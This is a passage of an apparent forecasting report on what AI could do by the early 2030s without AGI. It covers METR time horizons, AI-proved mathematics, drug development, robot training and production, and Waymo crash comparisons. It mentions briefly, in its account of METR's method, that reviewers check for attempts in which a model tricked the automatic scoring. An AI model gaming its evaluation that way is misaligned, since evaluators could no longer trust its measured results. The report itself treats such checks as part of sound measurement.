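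AI also has an advantage over people because many copies can collect experience at the same time. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can store and replay their experiences, and that identical copies can share the adjustments each makes as it learns. If 10,000 copies each work for a month, together they gather more than 800 years of experience.

The number of machines in use makes a big difference for rare failures. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in a million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million hours of use without a failure. That would take 34 years with ten machines running day and night, but about four months with 1,000. A company that already has many customers can therefore learn things that a newcomer with better software can't, unless the newcomer finds a simulator in which machines fail in the same ways as they do in the real world.

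Studying more cases at once does not give an answer sooner when the outcome itself is slow. If it takes five years to find out whether a treatment prevents heart attacks, a trial with ten million patients takes as long as one with ten, though its answer is more precise. Ten years leaves room for only two such trials in a row, so AI could learn from the first and test a single improvement in the second.

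Whether simulation can replace deployment thus depends on how well people already understand the system. Engineers know the physics of a cooling plant well enough to simulate much of it, but nobody has equations for how a particular team will react to a new manager. Simulation will probably replace most of the practice needed for short, often repeated physical tasks, but much less of the practice needed for tasks that depend on slow biological change or human decisions.

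AI could still learn skills that require deployment data by 2036, because systems that go into use in 2028 would have eight years to collect it. The more serious obstacle is that nobody will deploy a system in large numbers until it is fairly good, so skills where a half-competent system is useless or dangerous could remain without data. Human supervision can get around this, because a supervised system can do useful work and record its mistakes before anyone trusts it to work alone.

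### What more sensors would improve, and what they would not

By the early 2030s, more sensors should improve AI most where measurements arrive quickly, somebody can act on them and a clear result follows. Epoch AI, for example, reports live tests in which AI control of buildings' cooling systems cut energy use by 9–13%. The sensors record temperatures, the controller changes the settings, and the electricity meter soon shows whether the change helped. The data therefore include both actions and their results, which the car park footage lacks.

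The same conditions hold for traffic lights and for managing an electricity grid. Epoch AI cites pilot projects in which smarter traffic control cut emissions from cars waiting at junctions by 10%, and others in which better prediction raised the economic value of wind power by about 20%. The average installation may do worse than these pilots, but they show that narrow AI and fairly ordinary sensors can produce useful gains well before AGI. More sensors should also help systems detect machines that are about to fail, rising rivers and methane leaks from pipelines.

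General-purpose models could also get better at seeing. In 2025, Epoch AI found that they were still below human level on visual questions simpler than the text questions they could answer. More varied video, with information about depth and movement, should help them judge distances or follow an object that passes behind another. But much existing video remains unused, so a lack of cameras probably isn't limiting these abilities today.

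In health monitoring, wearables may get very good at detecting conditions that show up in the signal, such as an irregular heartbeat. Whether they can also advise people on what to do depends on access to medical records and on trials that compare treatments. A country that linked health records to these devices, with patients' consent, could have much better medical AI in 2036 than a country that had the same devices but didn't link them.

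Many of AI's current weaknesses have little to do with sensors. More cameras would not help a model choose a promising research question, notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing, or remember what it learned two months earlier. Recording every meeting in an office would supply some of the context that models lack, but the recordings would rarely show whether a decision was good, since that may become clear only years later or never. More sensors would also add little to AI's abilities in mathematics and programming, because models can already produce as much practice material as developers have the resources to check.

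## What could AI do in digital work and science by the early 2030s?

Programming and mathematics have the most detailed forecasts, and in both fields models can make their own practice material. Most programming forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Extending the trend to the end of 2030 gives a time horizon of anywhere from a week to 25 years of work, depending on how quickly we assume it doubles.

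### How METR measures the time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Each model gets six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for attempts in which it tricked the automatic scoring. METR fits the results with a logistic curve, which falls from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones.

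A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only where the results are mixed. A customer who paid for 20 attempts at each task, and could recognise a successful one, would therefore raise the success rate from about half to about two-thirds.

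In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). By April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3 hours 6 minutes. That is twelve times Sonnet's 80% horizon after 14 months, a doubling about every four months. METR later recalculated Sonnet's 80% horizon as about 20 minutes, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), but this lengthens the doubling time only slightly. Growth was slower in earlier years. Kwa, West and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

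The 80% figure from May 2026 is the latest safe starting point. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% horizon of the best models is now too long to measure reliably.

The tasks also come mostly from software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can complete three-hour tasks in software might manage only tasks of a few minutes elsewhere. Even the software tasks are tidier than most real work, and agents do substantially worse when METR judges their results as a whole rather than by automatic tests.

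Fithian's reanalysis gives more support for extending the trend. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may have come from models passing through a range of task lengths, from two to 30 minutes, where progress was easier. The best models are now past that range, and there is no sign of another like it, or of a sudden jump in difficulty, among the task lengths that METR has tested.

### From a week to 25 years

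*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend in a similar way, counts 40 hours as a working week, 167 as a month and 2,000 as a year. Four doublings in the roughly 56 months from early May 2026 to the end of 2030 would raise the time horizon from 3.1 hours to about 50 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings by the end of 2030 | Multiplier | 80% horizon at the end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
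| 4 months | 14 | 16,384 | About 51,000 hours, or 25 working years |
| 7 months | 8 | 256 | About 790 hours, or nearly five working months |
| 14 months | 4 | 16 | About 50 hours, or a little over a working week |

The answer depends mainly on the assumed doubling time. The fastest path ends a thousand times higher than the slowest, whereas halving the starting figure would delay each path by only one doubling time.

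We can't tell from past data which path is right. METR sees no sign that the time horizon is levelling off, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth. METR warns that if the curve is S-shaped, small differences in the data would imply wildly different ceilings. The uncertainty bands in *The Customer Is the Builder* don't help either, because they cover variation among the models included, not a change in the trend.

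A four-month doubling time does not fit a world without AGI. METR counts work as one long task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. A 25-year task would be more like an engineer spending a whole career on a single system, with each repair exposing the next fault. An AI that completed four out of five such tasks would surely be at least an automated coder. The AI Futures Project uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

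If the horizon doubles every seven months, the figure for 2030 is just about compatible with AGI not having been reached. But six more years at that pace would bring the horizon to several centuries, so without AGI, progress would have to slow soon after 2030.

A 14-month doubling time fits best. That is half the long-run pace, roughly what to expect if effective compute grew by half as many orders of magnitude a year as usual and the horizon kept growing in step with it. If this pace continued to the end of 2036, the 80% horizon would reach a little over ten working months. AI could reach that horizon on well-specified software tasks and still fail at much other cognitive work.

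This path slows down too early, in the middle of 2026, whereas 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing power to slow between 2028 and 2032. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that, it would reach about 240 hours, or six working weeks, by the end of 2030. By the end of 2036 it would exceed four working years, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of AGI unless the benchmark no longer indicated how well AI does other kinds of work. For a decade without AGI, a reasonable guess is that by the end of 2030 AI completes 80% of well-specified software tasks that take a person somewhere between one and six weeks.

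### What forecasters expected

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours or more in 2030. This means that AI could complete tasks that take people at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

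Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. That would take until October 2026 with a doubling time of four months, early 2027 with seven months and the end of 2027 with 14 months. The superforecasters' date is close to the one for the slowest doubling time in the table, while the experts' date implies a doubling time of about three years.

Many panellists probably answered before METR published the result for Mythos Preview, when the best 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours. Even starting from 1.5 hours, reaching eight hours in mid-2030 would mean a doubling time of about 21 months. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were also low. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, and Mythos Preview had nearly reached both by May. The median expert's date for eight hours looks too late, although slow forecasts like this one are more plausible if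 we assume that AGI is not reached.

### Why reliability matters so much

Agents must make fewer errors per step to complete longer jobs reliably. To finish 80% of jobs with 20 independent steps, an agent can get at most about one step in 90 wrong, and with 200 steps, about one in 900. The 14-month path makes the horizon 16 times as long by the end of 2030, so it requires agents to make a sixteenth as many errors per step or repair far more of them.

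Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons partly to models adapting better to their own mistakes. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answer without extended reasoning. In the cited experiments, Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate even at its hundredth turn when it reasoned at length. Telling a model to check its work doesn't always help, because models sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones.

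Many employers would want more than 80% reliability. If errors came at a constant rate, a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. The true figure is probably lower, because a constant rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was only a quarter. METR hasn't measured 99% horizons, which would need many more short tasks, but it expects them to grow at a similar rate. Four doublings would turn eight minutes into a little over two hours by the end of 2030, so an AI that completes a week-long job 80% of the time might be 99% reliable only on jobs that take an afternoon or less.

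How much this reduces its value depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose AI attempts a job that would take a person 50 hours and succeeds 80% of the time, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. If checking takes five hours, the job takes an average of 15 hours of human time, a saving of 70%. If checking takes 30 hours, the average rises to 40 hours and the saving falls to 20%.

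### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

In September 2025, Epoch AI projected what AI would do by 2030 in several sciences, using benchmarks instead of a single measure of task length. For each benchmark, it kept only the models that were the best when released. It rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant a perfect result, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores over time. On this curve, the odds of success grow by the same factor each year. If they quadruple annually, for example, a score of 20% would rise to 50%, 80% and then 94% over the next three years.

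| Field | Projection made in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | AI solves small, well-defined repairs in 2026 and research engineering problems of about eight hours in 2027. By 2030 it fixes faults and adds features by itself. | Roughly on course, or ahead |
| Mathematics | AI solves FrontierMath as early as 2027. It could plausibly prove substantial results by itself before 2030. | Overtaken |
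| Molecular biology | AI predicts how small molecules attach to proteins within a few years, and answers open-ended questions about laboratory methods by 2030. Predicting whether any two proteins interact takes longer. | Still a forecast |

The projections for software left out large, open-ended projects. Epoch AI gave the example of building a new database from high-level requirements, which arguably no benchmark covered at the time. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 built an operating system, which is work of about that kind, but one demonstration by its developer is little evidence of how often it would succeed at such projects.

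For science in general, Epoch AI expected AI assistants to raise productivity in desk work by at least 10–20%. It based this estimate on programming, where six of seven studies found gains of 20–70%. The seventh, arguably the most thorough, found that AI made developers 20% slower. All seven used models that are now well over a year old, so 10–20% looks like a low estimate for 2030.

Epoch AI also estimated how such gains would affect the whole economy. About 34% of work tasks in the United States can be done remotely. Doubling output in a tenth of those tasks would raise GDP by 1–2%, and doubling it in half of them would raise GDP by 6–10%. The effect is limited because tasks depend on each other. For example, a software company that writes twice as much code without selling any more of it doesn't double its revenue. The model doesn't estimate when the gains would arrive, which depends on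 adoption.

### Mathematics moved faster than almost anyone forecast

As early as September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Epoch AI's forecast for the benchmark was off by about a year, but the bigger surprise was that AI began to prove new theorems by itself. Epoch AI had no trend from which to predict this. Mathematicians it cited had expected a system that could solve FrontierMath to check calculations and do routine technical work, while people supplied the insight.

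Experts also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced a solution to one.

In May 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten more long-standing problems, and larger claims followed in the autumn.

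| Claim | Announced in 2026 | Independent checks by late November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The equations of fluid flow can break down (the Navier–Stokes problem) | 8 September | Mathematicians believe the proof, but the paper and the computer-checked version don't match |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results | 6 October | OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14; reviewing the rest will take time |
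| The Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in a small space, holds in all dimensions | 26 October | Experts can study the published proof |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on the speed of algorithms, is false | 26 October | Three specialists, including two who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to examine it |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted the formal proof |
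| VP ≠ VNP, a claim that some easily defined formulas are hard to compute | 23 November | Anthropic's proof passed three checking programs; no full human review is public |

Most of these proofs exist both as a paper in ordinary mathematical language and as a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. If the Lean version runs without errors, its final statement follows from its assumptions. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, and that the paper contains the same argument.

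For Navier–Stokes, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. For Yang–Mills, five physicists OpenAI convened checked that the formal statement matched the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page paper, which they don't claim to understand fully.

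The errors among the 722 manuscripts show why this checking matters. A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and two others depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only those made within a day of release.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the models fail. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI said each of its ten summer results cost under $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on. OpenAI tried thousands of questions for its October release, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, so most attempts presumably failed. A high failure rate matters little in mathematics if the checker is sound, because a failed attempt costs only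 money. In a field without a reliable checker, researchers would have to sort a few hundred good answers from thousands of plausible bad ones.

### Solving a problem is not running a research programme

People had stated all the famous problems on this list precisely, often decades earlier, and had agreed on what would count as a solution. Running a research programme also involves choosing questions, deciding which results deserve more work, abandoning bad ideas and explaining what the good ones mean.

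AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem gave mathematicians very little explanation. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. Researchers had wanted the problem solved largely because the solution might give them new tools for understanding turbulence, but nobody can yet follow the proof well enough to get those tools from it.

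Earlier work also helped AI a good deal. Mathematicians were already getting close to solving Navier–Stokes. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no similar groundwork for it and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

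The past year's results in mathematics are a reason not to rely too heavily on such guesses. The November results are also harder to dismiss as the completion of other people's work. On 24 November OpenAI released nine more papers, including claims to have found the exact theoretical speed limit for multiplying large matrices and an algorithm faster than the fast Fourier transform, which computers have used for signal processing for 60 years. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), many of the new results share one framework based on the geometry of tensors, which suggests that AI is building general tools as well as solving separate problems. If mathematicians confirm this, AI will already be doing one of the more creative parts of research, at least in mathematics.

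AI looks much weaker at open-ended work outside mathematics. Models failed METR's test of designing useful evaluations, and OpenAI's agents still can't complete most of the company's longer research tasks without help, even though people chose those tasks for them.

By the early 2030s, even without AGI, AI will probably settle large numbers of questions that people can state precisely and whose answers can be checked automatically. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, that could leave researchers mainly choosing problems and interpreting the answers. In most other fields, AI would speed up the parts of a project that resemble mathematics or programming, but people would still run the project.

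### Laboratories and clinics

Biology has fewer questions that a computer can settle alone. A model that predicts whether two proteins interact, for example, has to be extremely accurate to be useful. Suppose one pair in 1,000 interacts and a model classifies 99% of pairs correctly. Among 1,000 pairs, it would flag the real one and about ten false ones, so roughly nine in ten flagged pairs would be wrong, and someone would have to test them all in the laboratory. Epoch AI lists a high rate of false positives as the main problem with current predictions for arbitrary pairs.

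Better predictions still save laboratory time. The malaria researcher Matthew Higgins had struggled for years to work out a protein's structure. AlphaFold's prediction, combined with his own team's model, quickly showed how the protein worked. Epoch AI expects that by 2030 researchers will need fewer laboratory hours for each possible drug target and will be able to steer towards drugs that bind more strongly and are less toxic. Experiments would remain essential, partly because they supply data the models lack.

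Clinical trials are slower still, and intelligence does little to shorten them. A new drug typically takes eight years to get through trials and approval, so Epoch AI expects few if any of the drugs approved by 2030 to have benefited from the AI tools of 2025. AI could do more by improving the drugs that enter trials. About half fail at each of the three phases, so about one in eight gets through all three. If better design raised the success rate to 70% per phase, about one in three would get through, and companies would waste much less money on late failures.

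Early drug research takes longer than clinical trials. One study cited by Epoch AI found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new kind of target and the first clinical trial. Much of that time is spent on desk and laboratory work that AI could speed up. But even if AI cut the 28 years to 14, a drug for a target that scientists began to study in 2026 would not enter trials until 2040.

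Repurposed drugs and updated mRNA vaccines could reach patients sooner than most new drugs. AI tools have already suggested new uses for existing drugs, whose safety doctors know more about, and manufacturers can update mRNA vaccines each year without repeating the whole approval process. Most new drugs typically take eight years to get from trials to patients, so those available by late 2036 will have entered trials by about 2028. The AI of the next two years can still help design them, but the much stronger AI of the early 2030s will arrive too late to do so.

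## What could robots and vehicles do by the early 2030s?

Robots, like new drugs, reach people more slowly than software does because they have to work in the physical world. Progress is also very uneven. Waymo, a sister company of Google, gives hundreds of thousands of driverless taxi rides a week. But when Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the field for Epoch AI in February, in *Where Autonomy Works*, they found no robot that had cleaned a whole kitchen.

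### From camera image to motor command

Most factory robots repeat a movement that an engineer has programmed. Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to robot-arm motions. The instruction might be to put a cup in the dishwasher.

1. Cameras on the robot take pictures, and sensors in its joints measure the position of its arms. Some robots also have touch sensors, which can detect that a cup is slipping.
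2. Software converts the pictures, the measurements and the words of the request into numbers that the model can process together.
3. The model works out what to do. Its developers first trained it on huge numbers of images, videos and texts, so it can recognise a cup. They then trained it on recordings of robots, where the right answer is a movement instead of a word.
4. The model outputs the positions that each joint should reach over the next moment.
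5. A simpler controller turns these positions into electric currents for the motors. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Moving a cup is harder for AI than writing about one, partly because a robot has to react quickly. A two-second pause from a chatbot is slightly annoying, but a robot arm moving at half a metre a second travels a metre in that time. Small errors also take the robot into situations that its training data doesn't cover. If nobody knocked over a cup in the training recordings, the model has no example of what to do after knocking one over, so one mistake easily leads to another.

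Physical mistakes are also expensive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that two crashes led to the shutdown of entire driverless-car programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that even testing is expensive, because it requires either large-scale simulation or real hardware, and with hardware someone has to put everything back in place after each attempt.

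### The missing recordings

Training robots differs from training on text mainly because hardly anyone has recorded the movements a robot needs to learn. Knuhtsen, Patel and Ontiveros (2025) argue in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* that modern AI has turned most obstacles in robotics into data problems.

At 30 tokens per second of video, the rate that Villalobos and colleagues use, an hour of robot recordings comes to 108,000 tokens. As a rough estimate, matching a text training set of 30 trillion tokens would take about 280 million hours of recordings, or 140,000 people steering robots full-time for a year. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to $5.6 billion. Robots may need far less data, because their models start with what they have learned from text and images. Nobody knows how many words of text are equivalent to a second of recorded movement.

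Steering a robot by remote control, or teleoperation, produces the most useful data because software can record both what the cameras see and how the arms move. But a person needs at least an hour to produce each hour of recordings. This is manageable for a single skill. The company Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of its tasks in a "Robot Olympics" of household challenges, although its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time. Teaching a robot to handle variety takes much more data. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to train a robot to lace a shoe, and it succeeded in 70% of attempts. On a messier version of the task, the success rate was only 40%, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

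However, varied training data also helps. Physical Intelligence trained another model on data from about 104 homes, and Rivière and Denain report that it did almost as well in new homes as a model trained in them.

Training robots in simulation is much cheaper than training them in the real world, since thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. The skills that transfer best to real robots are those for moving around, which involves simpler contact forces than handling objects. Skild AI, which trains its software on simulations of many kinds of robot, has shown it adapting to jammed motors and missing limbs. Simulation is a weaker substitute for real practice at handling objects, because it is hard to make a simulated towel or cable bend and slip like a real one.

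The third source is ordinary video. Many online videos show people cooking and cleaning, but they don't record how hard people grip or which motor commands would make a robot copy them. The company 1X uses a model that generates video, then derives a robot's actions from that video. If the model can predict what folding a towel will look like, other software can try to find movements that would match the prediction. Stanford HAI reports that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, but that the move into physical spaces is still at an early stage.

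There is better evidence that broad training helps in general. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute found that a broadly trained model, fine-tuned for particular tasks, did at least as well on nearly every task as models trained on that task alone. General-purpose models can also supervise a robot, for example by rejecting a movement that is likely to fail. Anthropic found that this supervision currently makes a robot somewhat worse at tasks it can already do, but that the strongest models help with tasks it can't do alone.

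### Fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each one, they looked for the best robot of any shape and examined its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. Then they put the task into one of five classes.

| Readiness in February 2026 | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Commercial use | Picking and placing warehouse goods; inspecting things underwater |
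| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

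How hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how well robots do it. Navigation is far ahead of handling objects because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass. Warehouse robots do well because companies can arrange the building around them. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that stows and picks goods at close to human speed, works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are more than 99% reliable.

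How well robots handle laundry depends heavily on how much the items vary. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% of the work passing quality checks. Physical Intelligence's robots succeed with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. Both results are good enough to be useful somewhere, but a family's laundry is more like the mix of clothes Physical Intelligence's robots handled.

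Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Working 20 hours a day only partly makes up for this, although Rivière and Denain think it is enough. To match a person's eight-hour shift in 20 hours, a robot can be at most 2.5 times slower. A robot that is four times slower does five hours' worth of a person's work a day. It may still be worth buying if it is cheap, and speed hardly matters in an empty house.

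Much of the evidence comes from companies' own demonstrations, and many companies don't publish failure rates. Choosing the best robot for each task also overstates what any one robot can do, since a robot that folds laundry may be unable to do anything else. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that robots still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks.

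### How fast factories could build them

Even a perfect robot would take years to become common. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a second study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, compared with 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

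They therefore asked what would happen if robots became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027. They compared this with past surges in production, such as tanks in the Second World War and drones after the invasion of Ukraine, and then looked at factories and parts. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear sets that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six. Current supply would therefore allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of these reducers went to humanoids.

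Denain and Rivière conclude that if robots become good at most manual work very soon, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. Such rapid improvement in robots is doubtful if AI progress is slow enough to leave the world without AGI in 2036. If production only doubled every year from 2025, it would reach about 500,000 in 2030.

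Ten million humanoids working at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day would do the work of about 6 million people, in a world with more than 3 billion workers.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars are the most advanced example of a robot doing an entire job in public. They operate at Level 4 of the industry's automation scale, which means the car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. Level 5, which would cover all conditions, does not yet exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

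Waymo's service reached 14 American cities in early September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By the end of the month it had added Las Vegas and had more than 4,000 cars (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). It provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

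There are two main comparisons with human drivers, one from Waymo itself and one from Teoh and his colleagues, whose work IIHS funded.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless distance | 271 million miles, to June 2026 | 50 million miles, to the end of 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Those with a reported injury | Those a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
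| Human rate per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Waymo takes the human rate from police records in the same cities, leaves out freeways and adjusts for the districts where its cars drive most. Local figures matter because, on ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026). Waymo also raises the human rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

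Teoh and colleagues instead read the official reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged how serious each one was. They counted 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars. These judgements are subjective, but the result agrees with those of studies that used other methods. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

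The two comparisons differ most in Austin, where Waymo claims 84% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 4% more crashes overall, though from a small sample. They also differ widely in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer crashes overall. The San Francisco gap is probably partly due to Teoh and his colleagues comparing Waymo's cars, which drove mostly in the dense city, with human drivers across the whole region, including Oakland.

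Neither comparison settles whether the cars prevent deaths. At the human rate, 50 million miles would lead to about one fatal crash, so the absence of any in the IIHS data is weak evidence that they do. About half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Critics cited by Infobae add that the average human driver has an older car, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than average drivers in average cars on the same kinds of streets, but much weaker evidence that they crash less than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

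### How to automate a job without general intelligence

Waymo's cars drive only on roads that have been mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note. A detailed map gives the software the position of lanes and traffic lights before the car arrives, so the software mainly has to deal with what is moving or has changed. But someone has to map each new area first. Waymo started driving on freeways later than on city streets, and in 2026 it stopped using them for more than two months.

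Remote staff can help a car when it gets stuck. Waymo's staff assisted cars in California 161,824 times between July and September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. If each case took ten minutes and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, staff would have spent 27,000 hours helping with 2.2 million hours of driving, just over 1% of the time that human drivers would have needed.

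A company can automate nearly all the labour in a job without building a machine that can do all of it. Waymo chose which roads its cars would drive on and left the strangest situations to people. This works because such situations are rare, the car can often recognise them, and it can usually stop safely and wait for help. A robot carrying a hot pan has less time to wait, and one helping someone out of bed can't safely stop halfway.

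Even so, the process was slow. Google started the project in 2009, and the public service in Phoenix opened in 2020. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles there that year and 20.9 million in 2024.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for robots often come from small groups and can change a lot in a year. On Metaculus, 112 people forecast whether a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). They put the chance at 74% in July 2026, up from 45% the previous October. On Manifold, a prediction market, the probability that a reliable, general household robot will be developed before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December (*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*).

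These forecasts are compatible, because a cheap robot that can learn from video may still be unreliable. For precise work, the estimate in Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030, but only 19 people had contributed to it by June 2026.

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is much more optimistic about what happens once robots can do many physical jobs. He thinks production could reach a billion a year within five years, largely in converted car factories, and that the price could fall from about $100,000 to under $10,000. The price is believable because, if costs fall 20% each time production doubles, as Todd assumes, ten doublings from 10,000 robots a year would bring it to about $11,000.

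Producing a billion robots a year within five years is much harder to believe. The top of the plausible range in Denain and Rivière is 10 million a year after three years. Even from there, production would have to grow tenfold in each of the next two years to reach a billion. The fastest growth among their historical cases was 4.65-fold a year, for American synthetic rubber in the Second World War.

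Sceptics doubt that robot hardware is good enough. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant argues that today's humanoids are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. If so, better software would not be enough, because robots would also need hands with finer control and a better sense of touch. But Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers, so hands may limit robots less than they seem to.

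Manufacturers set production targets partly to attract investors and customers. Agility Robotics' US factory makes roughly 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and the company's target is 10,000. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus (2024) was a 10% chance that Tesla would mass-produce humanoids, on a question that closes at the end of 2027.

### Warehouses, roads and homes

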